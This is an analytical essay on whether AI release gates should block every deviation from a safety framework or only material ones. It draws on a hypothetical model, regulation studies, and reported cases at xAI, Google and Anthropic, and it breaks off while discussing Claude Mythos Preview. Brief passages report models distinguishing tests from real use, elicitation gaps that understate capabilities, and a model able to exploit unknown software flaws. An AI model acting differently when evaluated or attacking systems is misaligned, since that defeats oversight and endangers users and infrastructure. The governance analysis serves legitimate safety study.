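# Strict compliance or materiality thresholds: how AI release gates should treat deviations from a safety framework

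## Release gates, safety frameworks and what counts as a deviation

A release gate is the decision point at which an AI developer checks a model against stated requirements before deploying it. Most of those requirements come from the developer's safety framework, a published document that states which severe risks the company tests for, which safeguards it requires and who decides on release. These risks include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure, and a model that people can no longer control. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish one and comply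 with it.

A deviation is any difference, large or small, between what the framework requires and what the developer did. A test that finished a day late is a deviation, and so is a missing safeguard against weapons misuse. Decisions at the release gate are difficult because both can be listed under the same heading on the same form on the day the company wants to release the model.

### One model's passage through a gate

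METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample framework for developers to adapt, based mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. METR does not present it as ideal, but it is detailed enough to apply to a hypothetical model, here called Heron.

The developer starts assessing Heron when training begins. It runs light tests each time the effective computing power behind the model doubles, after each later phase of training, and before giving the model new tools. It runs the full assessment before release. Testers try to draw out the most that Heron can do, since a weak test makes a model look safer than it is. They compare the results with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger required safeguards. A model reaches one of METR's sample thresholds for cyber offence when it can solve, half the time, hacking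 problems that would take a median human expert eight hours.

If Heron reaches that level, the sample text requires identity checks on customers who want the advanced hacking abilities. It also requires security strong enough to stop most attackers from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which must be in place before the developer builds a model that capable. Someone then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the risk again. If it is, the developer writes up the tests, risks and safeguards in a model report, which goes to whoever signs off.

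Companies differ in who approves a release, and outsiders often can't tell who does. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), NVIDIA's framework requires approval from a business unit leader for a model at the fourth of five risk levels and from an independent committee at the fifth. OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group, but company leadership can override it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine companies, recommends abolishing that power. Its reviewers also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

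### How much of a framework is a checklist

METR's survey lists nine elements that recur across the twelve frameworks. All twelve include deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a procedure for updating the document. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine specify when tests take place, and nine set conditions for halting deployment. Eight set conditions for halting development, and seven commit the developer to drawing out a model's full ability during testing. METR found no conditions for halting deployment in the frameworks of Magic, Cohere and NVIDIA, so it is hard to know what would happen at those companies if a requirement were not met.

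The requirements within a single framework vary widely in how precisely a reviewer can check them. In METR's sample, "each doubling of computing power" and "at least every six months" are exact, so a reviewer with the logs can tell whether they were met. Whether risk is "acceptable" or safeguards are "sufficient" is a matter of judgement. OpenAI's framework also contains both kinds of requirement, and its central condition for releasing a highly capable model, that the associated risks be "sufficiently minimized", requires judgement.

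Judgement items dominate where the stakes are highest. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions such as pausing development. The paper argues that such wording makes it difficult to determine whether a company has kept its commitments. The scores rate the documents and don't directly measure conduct, and the paper grants that low marks may be natural in so young a field. The finding about wording still matters for release gates, because a gate can detect a deviation only if the framework contains a definite commitment to compare against.

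*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company could make vague commitments more definite by translating each one into controls that a reviewer marks yes or no. Its mock example starts from the aim that the safety case (the structured argument that a model is safe enough) should stay accurate after release. The controls include two named monitors, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each release. A reviewer could also grade each commitment as compliant, partially compliant or noncompliant, or rate the maturity of the process behind it on a five-level scale. All of this still requires judgement, but moves it to an earlier date and to the person who writes the controls, who decides, for example, that two monitors are enough.

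Even an exact numerical limit can leave room for dispute about which models it covers. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written by Brittney Gallagher for the Midas Project, a watchdog group, describes a case at xAI. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

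### Strict compliance and the materiality threshold

Strict compliance means that any deviation blocks release until the developer fixes it. The main alternative is a materiality threshold, under which only sufficiently serious deviations block release and the developer may go ahead despite lesser ones, usually with a record of what was missing. A reviewer who applies a threshold may find substantial compliance, meaning that the developer met the requirements in every respect that matters, despite some deviations.

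How demanding either rule is depends on how the framework words its requirements. Strict compliance with "sufficient safeguards" demands very little if the person signing also decides what is sufficient, because the requirement already allows tolerance and there is no deviation once that person is satisfied. Strict compliance with "a filter that blocks 95% of test attacks" is more demanding, because a test result can show a deviation whatever that person thinks. Two companies could therefore both announce that they reject every deviation and still run gates that differ considerably in strictness.

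Homewood and colleagues describe nearly the same choice between rules. After a review finds gaps, they write, a company could delay nothing, delay certain actions until it complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies in all areas. They offer three packages of recommendations, from minimalist to comprehensive, and even in the comprehensive one they recommend delay only until the company complies in key areas. This is a materiality threshold that the company sets itself, preferably before the review starts.

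### Five kinds of deviation

Deviations differ in size and also in how the requirement came to be unmet, which determines what the person at the gate has to find out. The examples below all concern Heron, which is invented.

| Kind | Example | What the signatory still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Late | The six-monthly reassessment finishes nine days after the deadline. | Whether anything went wrong in those nine days |
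| Omitted | The framework requires tests after every phase of later training. The team ran three phases and tested after two. | What the third test would have found |
| Substituted | The framework requires an attack exercise by an outside team. The developer used its own automated tool, which its security staff consider just as good. | Whether the staff are right |
| Failed on the merits | A filter has to block 95% of test attacks and blocks 91%. | How much harm could pass through the difference |
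| Disputed | The framework requires new tests after a "material" gain in performance. An update doubles Heron's mathematics score and moves nothing else. | Whether there is a deviation at all |

These kinds of deviation can overlap. A test that is late on release day is effectively omitted from that day's decision. The xAI case is a failure on the merits under Gallagher's reading and a dispute about wording under the company's. Substitution is also a problem because the people vouching for the substitute are often the ones who decided against the original.

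A failure on the merits is sometimes the worst deviation in the table, but it is also the only one where the developer has measured the shortfall and knows its size. An omission can seem less serious because there is no bad result to report.

### Gaps in procedure and gaps in protection

A gap in procedure means a required step did not happen as written. A gap in protection means the model can do harm the safeguards were supposed to prevent. Either can exist without the other.

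Heron's late reassessment is purely a procedural lapse if the results match those of six months earlier and nothing happened in between. A release can also meet every procedural requirement and still have a safeguard that doesn't work. For example, a company can have two appointed monitors and still let its safety case go out of date. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a developer could carry out an evaluation exactly as promised and still miss a dangerous ability. For this reason, Homewood and colleagues separate compliance reviews, which assess whether the company followed its framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and its implementation are good enough for the risk.

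The awkward case lies between these, where a gap in procedure can hide a gap in protection. The test that the team skipped after the third phase of training is an example. That phase may only have made Heron more polite, or it may have taught the model to chain together hacking tools and carried it over the eight-hour threshold, in which case the identity checks should be in force and aren't. Either way, the file shows one test missing out of three. Only the missing test would show the signatory how large the gap in protection is, so calling the omission minor means guessing at the result.

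Something like this seems to have happened in public in February 2026, when Google shipped a new version of the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model. Google's framework calls for evaluation when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", and the new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. According to Gallagher, when the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson first pointed to those of the earlier model and later said that the company had run additional ones, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. If those additional tests were thorough, only the paperwork was missing and users lost no protection, but people outside Google had no way to tell whether they were thorough.

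### Responses between pass and reject

In practice, a developer has more options in these cases than "ship" or "don't ship".

The developer can fix the deviation and resubmit, for example by running the third test or retraining the filter until it blocks 95%. This works well for late and omitted items when time allows, but it doesn't help with a disputed item until somebody rules on the wording.

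Conditional release makes the model available under limits that compensate for what is missing, such as restricting it to a few vetted customers or turning off the risky function. Naver, the South Korean internet company, includes a version of this in its framework. If it identifies a risk below the highest level, it may open the system only to authorised users or withhold it until further safety measures are in place.

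A waiver is a recorded decision by an authorised person to proceed even though a requirement has not been met. The requirement stays in force, and the record shows who decided and, ideally, why. METR's nine common elements do not include a waiver procedure. OpenAI's leadership can override its advisory group, which comes close to a waiver, but overruling advice is looser than setting aside a named requirement in writing.

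An amendment changes the framework itself, so the same conduct is no longer a deviation. All twelve frameworks provide for their own revision, with good reason, since thresholds written two years ago may measure the wrong thing. But an amendment also leaves the least trace at the gate. Unlike a waiver, it creates no exception for a later reader to count, so the reader has to compare versions of the document. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that had weakened commitments without clear justification, and they point out that without a change log, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is adapting its framework or retreating from its commitments. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached their own danger thresholds.

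### What is known about adherence

No one outside the companies can say with any confidence how often developers deviate from their frameworks, or in which of the five ways. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues described external assessment of compliance as limited, because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and there are no standardised external audits. The nearest thing to a precedent they cite is a study of earlier voluntary commitments by AI companies, which found that the companies had fulfilled them unevenly.

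The evidence since then is of two kinds, and neither yields a rate. The first is the grades in the Future of Life Institute's index, for which seven experts judged published material and survey answers up to June 2026. They gave Anthropic the highest mark for safety frameworks, a B-. The index describes the frameworks of the leading Western developers as sometimes lacking quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. This is useful evidence about the rules, but a panel reading public documents cannot see whether a particular test took place on a particular day.

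The other sort consists of allegations. Gallagher's article sets out disputed episodes at OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, and the Midas Project has since accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. A watchdog looks for violations, so its list shows that serious disputes occur but not how many requirements the same companies met. It can also only find what leaves a public trace, so it could easily spot a missing report but could hardly detect a skipped internal test. Gallagher's complaint that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model ships seems more important, and it holds whichever side was right in each episode.

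Outside checking may soon improve. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that third parties with deep access to non-public information verify developers' safety claims, so that the public need not rely on companies "grading their own homework". In September 2026 six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes independent external assessment of their controls, but according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* it sets no detailed standards for what an auditor must test. OpenAI has since signed agreements with four outside evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, but reports are still to come. The assignments described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concern protection, specifically how models behave in training and whether the company's monitoring would catch misconduct. They do not appear to include a line-by-line check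 of whether OpenAI did what its framework requires before a release.

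## The arguments for rejecting every deviation and for tolerating small ones

The case for strict compliance rests mostly on a conflict of interest. As long as outsiders cannot check line by line whether a developer followed its framework, the person who decides that a deviation is too small to matter will usually work for the company that wants to release the model. The main argument for a materiality threshold is that the people who wrote the framework did not know exactly which requirements would turn out to matter.

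### Who judges that a deviation is small

Suppose the team testing Heron, the invented model from the previous section, has skipped one of three rounds of tests. Under a materiality threshold, someone has to decide whether the omission matters, and she knows that the launch is on Thursday and what a postponement would cost. This could sway her even if she is honest, because the answer is uncertain and she has a strong reason to prefer one. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a book chapter on how governments should regulate the most capable AI systems, assumes outright that developers' incentives are not aligned with the public interest.

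Government agencies have a milder version of the problem because, unlike a developer's head of safety, an official who grants a waiver doesn't work for the applicant. In *Unrules*, Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters (2021) studied the waivers, exemptions and exceptions that regulators use to lift or limit an obligation. They argue that these can spare firms a needless burden and save public resources, but that too much discretion to grant them lets businesses gain undue influence over the law.

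One reply is to give the decision to someone with nothing to gain from the release, but that person may not know enough to make it. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. They still think regulators are better placed to assess whether a company's practices are adequate than to write detailed rules for it, so outsiders may be able to judge whether a deviation is material sooner than they could write the whole checklist.

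Strict compliance removes only some of this discretion, because the developer still decides what is "sufficient" and can amend the framework. The argument from self-interest is therefore strongest when the requirement is exact and someone else must approve amendments.

A strict rule is also easier for outsiders to check. Schuett and colleagues contrast a speed limit of 70 miles per hour with an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed. A camera can show whether a driver broke the limit, but people can argue over whether any given speed was reasonable. At a release gate, an outsider enforcing a strict rule only has to show that a test was not run. Under a materiality threshold, the outsider also has to show that the missing test mattered, and most of the evidence for that is inside the company.

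But a developer could give outsiders much of this benefit without blocking anything, by publishing every deviation and its reasons for going ahead. Some evidence suggests that detection matters more than punishment. *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, a study of nursing-home managers, found partial support for an effect of the certainty of detection on compliance, and none for an effect of the certainty or severity of sanctions. However, regulators there had only a narrow range of sanctions, and a blocked release could cost an AI company far more than any of those sanctions cost a nursing home, so the result may not apply to AI releases.

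### Promises made before the deadline

A developer usually writes its safety framework when no particular launch depends on the wording, so its staff can decide what they would want to know about a dangerous model without considering the effect on the quarter's revenue. Strict compliance keeps those calmer judgements in force on release day. If the release team can reopen each requirement that day, the framework does little more than list topics for the team to discuss under pressure.

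People write a safety framework under less pressure than they face when deciding on a release, but they also know less at that point. They may have required a hacking test that every new model now passes, so that running it again teaches nobody anything. Defenders of strictness answer that the company should then amend the framework, because an amendment applies to every later model and outsiders can challenge it. This answer works only if amending takes longer than the launch can wait. Otherwise, the company can remove any requirement that blocks a launch. A strict gate therefore needs a slow amendment procedure, which makes errors in the framework last longer.

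### Whether small gaps stay small

Safeguards usually work in layers, so shortfalls multiply. Suppose Heron has three independent filters and each lets through 10% of harmful requests. Together they let through 0.1%. If each slips to 15%, the three together let through about 0.34%, more than three times as much, though a reviewer looking at one filter might well call its change minor. Three separate waivers could produce that increase without anyone having decided to accept it.

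A developer can keep small deviations from accumulating without rejecting every one, by judging all open deviations together and capping their number. Someone then has to keep the list and refuse a fifth small request after granting four, which is hard for the person who granted them. The literature on the Space Shuttle accidents calls this gradual acceptance of deviations "normalization of deviance".

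Another argument for strictness is that how a company handles easy requirements suggests how it handles hard ones. A developer that fails to finish a reassessment that has been on its calendar for six months may also be careless with tests that are difficult to run and that nobody outside can inspect. But a good team short of time may neglect paperwork so that it can run the tests properly.

*The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) reports evidence from nursing-home inspections in its comparison of Australian and American regulation. Researchers in Wisconsin rated the quality of care in 65 homes with a short instrument and found almost no association (0.12) between the ratings and the number of faults that government inspectors had cited. A later study in three states found that the total severity of the faults tracked the quality of care better than their number did.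 Weighing deviations was therefore more informative than counting them, which supports proportionality. The support is modest because inspectors cited faults so inconsistently that even a real link between small faults and bad care would have been hard to see.

### Mistakes in the framework

Even a careful drafter will set some thresholds at the wrong level and write some requirements that cover cases she didn't foresee. Schuett and colleagues assume the risks of advanced AI are poorly understood and change quickly, and that many safety practices are still immature. They therefore advise governments to start mostly with broad principles, such as requiring systems to be safe and secure, and to add specific rules over time. They write that specific rules give developers more certainty and cost less to enforce, but go out of date and encourage box-ticking.

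In *Going by the Book* (1982), the classic complaint about strict enforcement of imperfect rules, Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan call the problem regulatory unreasonableness. An inspector is unreasonable in this sense when she insists on the letter of a rule at a site where compliance brings none of the intended benefit.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite saw an inspector in Chicago avoid this. A regulation barred a man and a woman in adjoining rooms from sharing a toilet. Neither resident could use the toilet, and moving would have upset either of them, so the inspector said he would overlook the violation. He also warned the managers that a colleague might cite them for it. His decision was humane and sensible, but it left the home with a rule whose enforcement depended on which inspector visited. Such unofficial tolerance is arguably worse than either a strict rule or a written exception, because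 nobody can rely on it and nobody records it.

Whether to write the exception down beforehand depends on how much effort that takes and how much it saves later. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) explains that lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while adjudicators give a standard its content afterwards. A rule takes more effort to create because somebody has to work out the right answer in advance. A standard takes more effort to use because everyone who acts under it, and every adjudicator, has to work out the answer again. Rules are therefore worth the extra effort when the same situation comes up often, and standards suit situations that are rare or differ a good deal from one another.

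A materiality threshold worded only as "block serious deviations" is a standard in this sense. A developer could also state its tolerance as a rule, for example that a reassessment may finish up to fourteen days late if nobody has trained the model further. Late reassessments probably recur often enough to justify writing such a rule. Safeguard failures of a kind nobody foresaw do not, so the developer has to judge whether to tolerate them when they happen.

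Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. The distinction matters for the fourteen-day rule, which is set in advance but crude, so it will sometimes excuse a delay that mattered or block one that didn't. Kaplow's analysis needs a correction for release gates, because a developer that applies a materiality threshold to itself judges its own conduct, whereas a legal standard is applied by an adjudicator who took no part in the conduct. Since the developer has an interest in the answer, deciding late saves less than it appears to.

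### How often a strict gate would block a sound release

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a framework has 60 requirements, each with an independent 2% chance of a harmless failure, such as a signature that arrives a day late. A strict gate passes a sound release only if all 60 requirements are met. The probability of that is 0.98^60, or about 0.30, so the gate blocks about 70% of sound releases.

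The result depends heavily on both the number of requirements and the failure rate. With 20 requirements the gate blocks 33% of sound releases, and with 60 requirements and a failure rate of 0.5% it blocks 26%. A strict gate would probably lower the failure rate itself, since staff who know that a late signature will stop a launch have reason to collect signatures early. The 70% is best read as an estimate for when a strict gate is first introduced, before anyone has adapted. The delay from each block also varies, because a team can supply a missing signature in an hour but may need weeks to rerun a test.

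The assumption that failures are independent matters even more. Suppose instead that one release in five is rushed, that each item in a rushed release has a 10% chance of failing, and that nothing fails in the other releases. The average failure rate is still 2%, but the gate now blocks about 20% of all releases, including almost every rushed one and none of the rest. A block is also more informative, because it identifies a rushed release, which somebody ought to look at again. If real failures cluster in this way, the complaint that strict gates mostly stop sound releases over trivia is much weaker.

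### How people adapt to a strict gate

Blocking a release over a trivial deviation takes time from people who could be looking for dangerous abilities. It may also teach them to see the gate as an obstacle to get past, which can lead them to meet its requirements only in form. Braithwaite and Braithwaite report that when American inspectors assessed nursing homes' activities programmes by counting the residents taking part, managers responded by wheeling in residents who were asleep. One manager told the researchers, "You can achieve paper compliance without real compliance," and managers explained how to build a paper trail that matched the inspectors' forms.

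Tolerance alone would not solve this, because the managers who gamed the measure would have had the same reason to do so if the inspectors had forgiven small shortfalls. Checklists are also not always empty paperwork, since some hospitals have recorded fewer deaths after introducing them. The complaint is fairest against a gate that blocks a launch for a late form just as it would for a failed safeguard, because staff then have no reason to put more effort into the safeguard.

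Strictness may also reduce the goodwill of the people a regulator inspects. *Trust and Compliance* (Braithwaite, 1994) used inspections of 410 Australian nursing homes and found that compliance improved more where there was a perception of trust. Inspectors also treated homes that were untrustworthy and at risk of slipping into poor care with more suspicion, so part of the association may reflect good judgement about whom to trust.

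Strict enforcement can also weaken the framework itself. If any unmet promise can stop a launch, whoever drafts the promises has a reason to make fewer of them and word them loosely. "We will run an outside attack exercise before every release" becomes "we will seek outside input as appropriate", and almost any release can then pass the strict gate. Stelling and colleagues found a good deal of such wording, but most of those documents date from when frameworks were voluntary, so strict enforcement can't be its only cause. The best reply from supporters of strict compliance is that someone other than the developer should set the framework's minimum content. Where nobody does, a developer that makes precise promises and sometimes asks for a waiver may be safer than one that fully complies with vague ones.

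### Thirty-one standards against five hundred

Much of the case for exact requirements assumes that reviewers will apply them more consistently than broad ones. Braithwaite and Braithwaite's main finding is that nursing-home inspectors seem to have applied broad standards more consistently. In 1987 Australia introduced 31 broad standards for nursing homes, including that staff respect residents' dignity and that the home feels homelike. The American federal list had grown to more than 500 standards by 1986. Reforms that year cut it to 357, but a 1987 law added many more, and most American inspectors ended up checking over a thousand rules once state law was included. Braithwaite and Braithwaite say they began the research embarrassed by how vague the Australian list was.

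To test it, they placed an independent rater, an experienced nurse, in each of 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria alongside the government's team of two or three inspectors. The rater and the team did not discuss the standards during the visit. Each then graded every standard as met, requiring action or requiring urgent action. They gave the same grade on the homelike environment in 88% of homes, and in 94% after comparing notes. The reliability coefficient for the total score was 0.93 before they conferred, where 1 means perfect consistency. Braithwaite and Braithwaite compared this with three American studies in which two teams had inspected the same homes.

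| Place | Homes | Second inspection | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales and Victoria | 50 | One rater, during the official visit | Coefficient of 0.93 for total scores |
| Wisconsin | 20 | Federal team, about 30 days after the state team | Both teams cited 8% of the 437 faults |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | Second team, during the official visit | Both teams cited 58% of the faults |
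| Tennessee | 21 | Second team, after a one-day interval | It cited 25% of the regulations that the first team had cited |

Braithwaite and Braithwaite watched 44 American and 59 Australian nursing home inspections. They concluded that nobody can keep 500 standards in mind, so American inspectors formed a general view of the home and then looked for a regulation to cite. The inspectors marked the remaining standards as met, often without discussing them. One team passed a home on every dietary standard because its food problems looked too serious to examine in the time available. Two weeks later, a dietician failed it on many of them. The long list gave inspectors more discretion, because they could choose which rule to invoke and how many times to cite the same fault. The Australian teams met after each visit to review the evidence on all 31 of their standards.

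The Australian coefficient in the table measures agreement on total scores, while the American percentages measure how often two teams cited the same fault, so the two are not directly comparable. Two American teams that each found twenty faults in a home would agree perfectly on the total even if they had only five faults in common. The Australian grades for single standards allow a fairer comparison, although they include agreement that a standard was met, which is easy to reach when nearly every home passes. But easy passes do not account for the result, because fewer than half the homes met 12 of the 31 standards, and the raters agreed about failures as often as about passes.

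Braithwaite and Braithwaite acknowledge other weaknesses. Their hypothesis "may simply not be true", they write, since none of the studies was large and all had design flaws. The raters used their own discretion to fill a quota of Australian homes, although they chose homes with more problems than average. The study did not test whether inspectors in different states would agree, and the fieldwork suggested that they often wouldn't. A longer list also gives inspectors more ways to file the same fault under the wrong heading. Australia and the United States differed in more than the length of their lists. In Australia, 93% of directors of nursing had attended a course on the new standards, so everyone involved had learned to read them in much the same way.

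Inspectors can also agree and be wrong. American inspectors watched staff hand out medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more. Australian inspectors consistently missed such errors because they didn't look for them. Braithwaite and Braithwaite describe the Australian process as reliable at finding the problems that a shallow search can expose. Similarly, two reviewers at a release gate might agree that a model's safeguards are sufficient after both talked to the same cooperative staff and neither attacked the safeguards.

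For release gates, the study is more informative about how long the list of requirements should be and how to word it than about whether to tolerate deviations. A developer could adopt 31 broad requirements and still let any failure block the launch. The study does weaken the belief that breaking each commitment into many yes-or-no controls, as Homewood and colleagues propose, will make reviewers more consistent, at least when there are more controls than a team can discuss in a day. The case for broad requirements is probably weaker in AI than in nursing. Two nurses can agree on what a neglected patient looks like because they share a training and have seen hundreds of patients, while people who assess dangerous AI abilities don't yet have comparable training or experience.

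### The price of delay

Delaying a release loses the developer revenue and deprives users of the new model's benefits. It can also reduce safety. If Heron's filter blocks 91% of test attacks where the framework requires 95%, but the filter on the model it would replace blocks only 80%, a strict gate keeps the worse filter in service. Defenders of strictness can reply that most delays are short and that the harms in question are severe and sometimes irreversible. How severe the harms must be to justify strictness depends on how well the reviewer judges deviations.

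A second calculation, also with invented inputs, makes the comparison explicit. Assume that each release has one deviation and that the reviewer never blocks a harmless one. Let q be the share of deviations that are dangerous, m the chance that the reviewer misses a dangerous one, D the loss from a delay and H the loss from a dangerous release.

A strict gate blocks every time, so it costs D per deviation. Under a materiality threshold the reviewer catches a dangerous deviation with probability q(1 − m), which costs D, and misses one with probability qm, which costs H. Harmless deviations cost nothing. Strictness is cheaper when D is less than q(1 − m)D + qmH, and rearranging gives the condition

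H/D > 1 + (1 − q)/(qm).

If 5% of deviations are dangerous and the reviewer misses a fifth of those, rejecting every deviation does less harm on average than tolerating small ones when a dangerous release is more than 96 times as harmful as a delay. The table gives this break-even ratio for other values.

| Share of deviations that are dangerous (q) | Reviewer misses 20% (m = 0.2) | Reviewer misses 50% (m = 0.5) |
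|---|---|---|
| 1% | 496 | 199 |
| 5% | 96 | 39 |
| 20% | 21 | 9 |

The result depends mainly on qm, the chance that a deviation is dangerous and gets through. Nobody has measured q or m for AI releases. H is just as uncertain, because it is an average over all dangerous releases, including the many that might never lead to harm. Two people who agree on everything else could support opposite rules because they make different guesses about how often a dangerous release ends in catastrophe. Suppose a delay costs $50 million and a catastrophe $1 trillion, with q at 5% and m at 20%, as in the main example. If one dangerous release in a thousand ends in catastrophe, H is $1 billion, or 20 times the cost of a delay, and tolerance is cheaper. If one in a hundred does, H is 200 times the cost of a delay, and strictness is cheaper.

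The ratio also depends on whose losses are counted. The developer bears most of D, while much of H would fall on other people. A company that expects to bear a tenth of the damage will calculate a ratio of 50 when the ratio for the public is 500, and will sincerely conclude that tolerance is the cheaper rule.

Several of the formula's simplifications favour tolerance. Real reviewers block some harmless deviations, and if they block 30% of them, the break-even falls from 96 to about 68. The formula also leaves out the staff time that review takes. Other simplifications favour strictness, because the formula assumes that a strict gate detects every deviation, that the delay cures it, and that the rule has no effect on how staff behave. If strictness leads staff to hide gaps or write weaker requirements, the gate provides less protection than the formula implies.

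If a release has three independent deviations, the break-even falls from 96 to about 32, because a single delay removes three chances of harm. Correlation between the deviations can raise or lower it. If the three are either all dangerous or all harmless, and the reviewer examines each independently, she has three chances to notice the danger, and the break-even rises to nearly 2,400. If whatever hides one danger from her hides all three, it returns to 96. A rushed launch could be worse than any of these cases, because haste makes deviations more likely to be dangerous and the reviewer more likely to miss the danger. If haste raises q to 20% and m to 50%, strictness is already the better rule when a dangerous release does more than nine times as much harm as a delay.

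## Anthropic's missed requirements and the dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Developers rarely list their own deviations from their safety frameworks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a partial exception. It published the first such framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and a year later it reported four ways it had fallen short of the policy. After Anthropic announced a far more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, an outside critic accused it of another lapse. Whether that lapse happened is in dispute.

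### Four lapses in the policy's first year

The 2023 policy required Anthropic to test its models for dangerous abilities at set intervals and to have stronger safeguards ready before a model reached the next level of danger. Anthropic lists these lapses in its October 2024 review, published on its page of updates to the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

| Requirement | What Anthropic did | Why it called the risk minimal | What it changed |
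|---|---|---|---|
| Test models every three months | Finished the latest round three days late | The extra time produced better tests | Clarified how to count the interval and lengthened it to six months |
| Test autonomy with the placeholder tasks named in the policy | Replaced the tasks without amending the policy, as one reading required | The new tasks were a stronger test of work that takes an expert two to eight hours | Removed the ambiguity and promised to clarify others earlier |
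| Draw out the most a model can do | Left basic techniques out of some tests | It thought the tests were unlikely to have understated the models' abilities by much, and an internal report disclosed the gaps | Began to track such gaps systematically |
| Build a sixfold scaling buffer into the tests | Did not design the tests in one domain around the buffer | Abilities were improving smoothly with scale, and it relied on observation and rough predictions | Replaced the buffer with informal estimates |

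One of the missing techniques was best-of-N, in which testers give the model several attempts and count the best. Another was chain-of-thought prompting, in which they ask it to reason in steps before it answers. The scaling buffer was a safety margin under which a test was supposed to give warning early enough that a model with six times the effective computing power would still fall short of the dangerous level of capability. The policy also called for new tests after each fourfold increase in computing power, so a sixfold buffer would have covered the whole gap between tests.

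Anthropic concluded that all four lapses posed minimal risk to the safety of its models. It gave no measurements to support this conclusion and did not report that anyone outside the company had checked it.

### Which lapse could have hidden a danger

The three-day delay was probably harmless. If the extra time did improve the tests, strictly enforcing the deadline would have led to worse ones. Anthropic's response is more debatable, because it extended the interval between assessments by three months after an overrun of only three days. In the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company explains that the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. That is a good reason for a longer interval, but later training and new tools can now add to a model's abilities for twice as long before a full assessment.

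Replacing the autonomy tasks could have hidden a danger only if the new tasks were a weaker test. Anthropic believed they were stronger, and it may well have been right, since it had described the original tasks as placeholders in its policy. But the people who vouched for the new tasks worked for Anthropic, which had also chosen those tasks.

The missing elicitation techniques are more worrying because they affect the test result that every later decision depends on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 10% of attempts and the threshold is a 50% success rate. Testers who allow one attempt will record 10% and pass the model. If they allow ten independent attempts, at least one will succeed about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10), which puts the model over the threshold. An attacker who can tell a good attempt from a bad one can also make ten attempts and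 use the best. Running the tests with the missing techniques was the best way to find out how far the results underestimated the model, though Anthropic thought a large underestimate unlikely.

The missing buffer made this worse, because a safety margin exists partly to absorb measurement errors and Anthropic may have underestimated its models' abilities. In its review, Anthropic assessed the two lapses separately and judged the risk from each to be low, but it didn't say whether they affected the same tests. If they did, the model could have been closer to a threshold than the result showed, and the test had no buffer to cover the difference.

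Under a strict gate, Anthropic could have fixed the elicitation gap by rerunning some tests, which would have delayed the release. The missing buffer would have blocked release until the company either solved a research problem or amended the policy, because by Anthropic's own account nobody could yet predict with confidence how far a model was from a threshold.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's RSP, published along with the review, replaced the sixfold buffer with a requirement for informal estimates of how further scaling would affect a model's abilities. It also dropped a rule that testers spend 1% of computing power on drawing out those abilities, and instead required them to match the effort expected of potential attackers. Both changes are scientifically defensible, but they make future deviations harder to find. A reviewer can check whether a test included a sixfold buffer, but almost any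 written estimate would satisfy the requirement for an informal one. Anthropic concluded from the review that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company needed to track its own compliance better.

### Claude Mythos Preview before its announcement

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, relies much more on publication than earlier versions did. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that assesses the dangers from its models and its reasons for going ahead despite them. The report covers every publicly deployed model, as well as any model used only inside the company that Anthropic determines could pose significant risks "above and beyond those posed by our public models".

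Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish a discussion of how a new model affects the latest report's analysis in two cases. It must do so when it publicly deploys a model that it considers significantly more capable than those in the report, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model is risky enough to belong in a Risk Report.

Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview widely inside the company on the day version 3.0 took effect. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, signs during training had worried the company enough to hold, for the first time, a 24-hour review before widespread internal use, looking for evidence that the model might damage the company's own systems. In later tests, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic therefore decided against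 general release and offered the model to partner organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work only.

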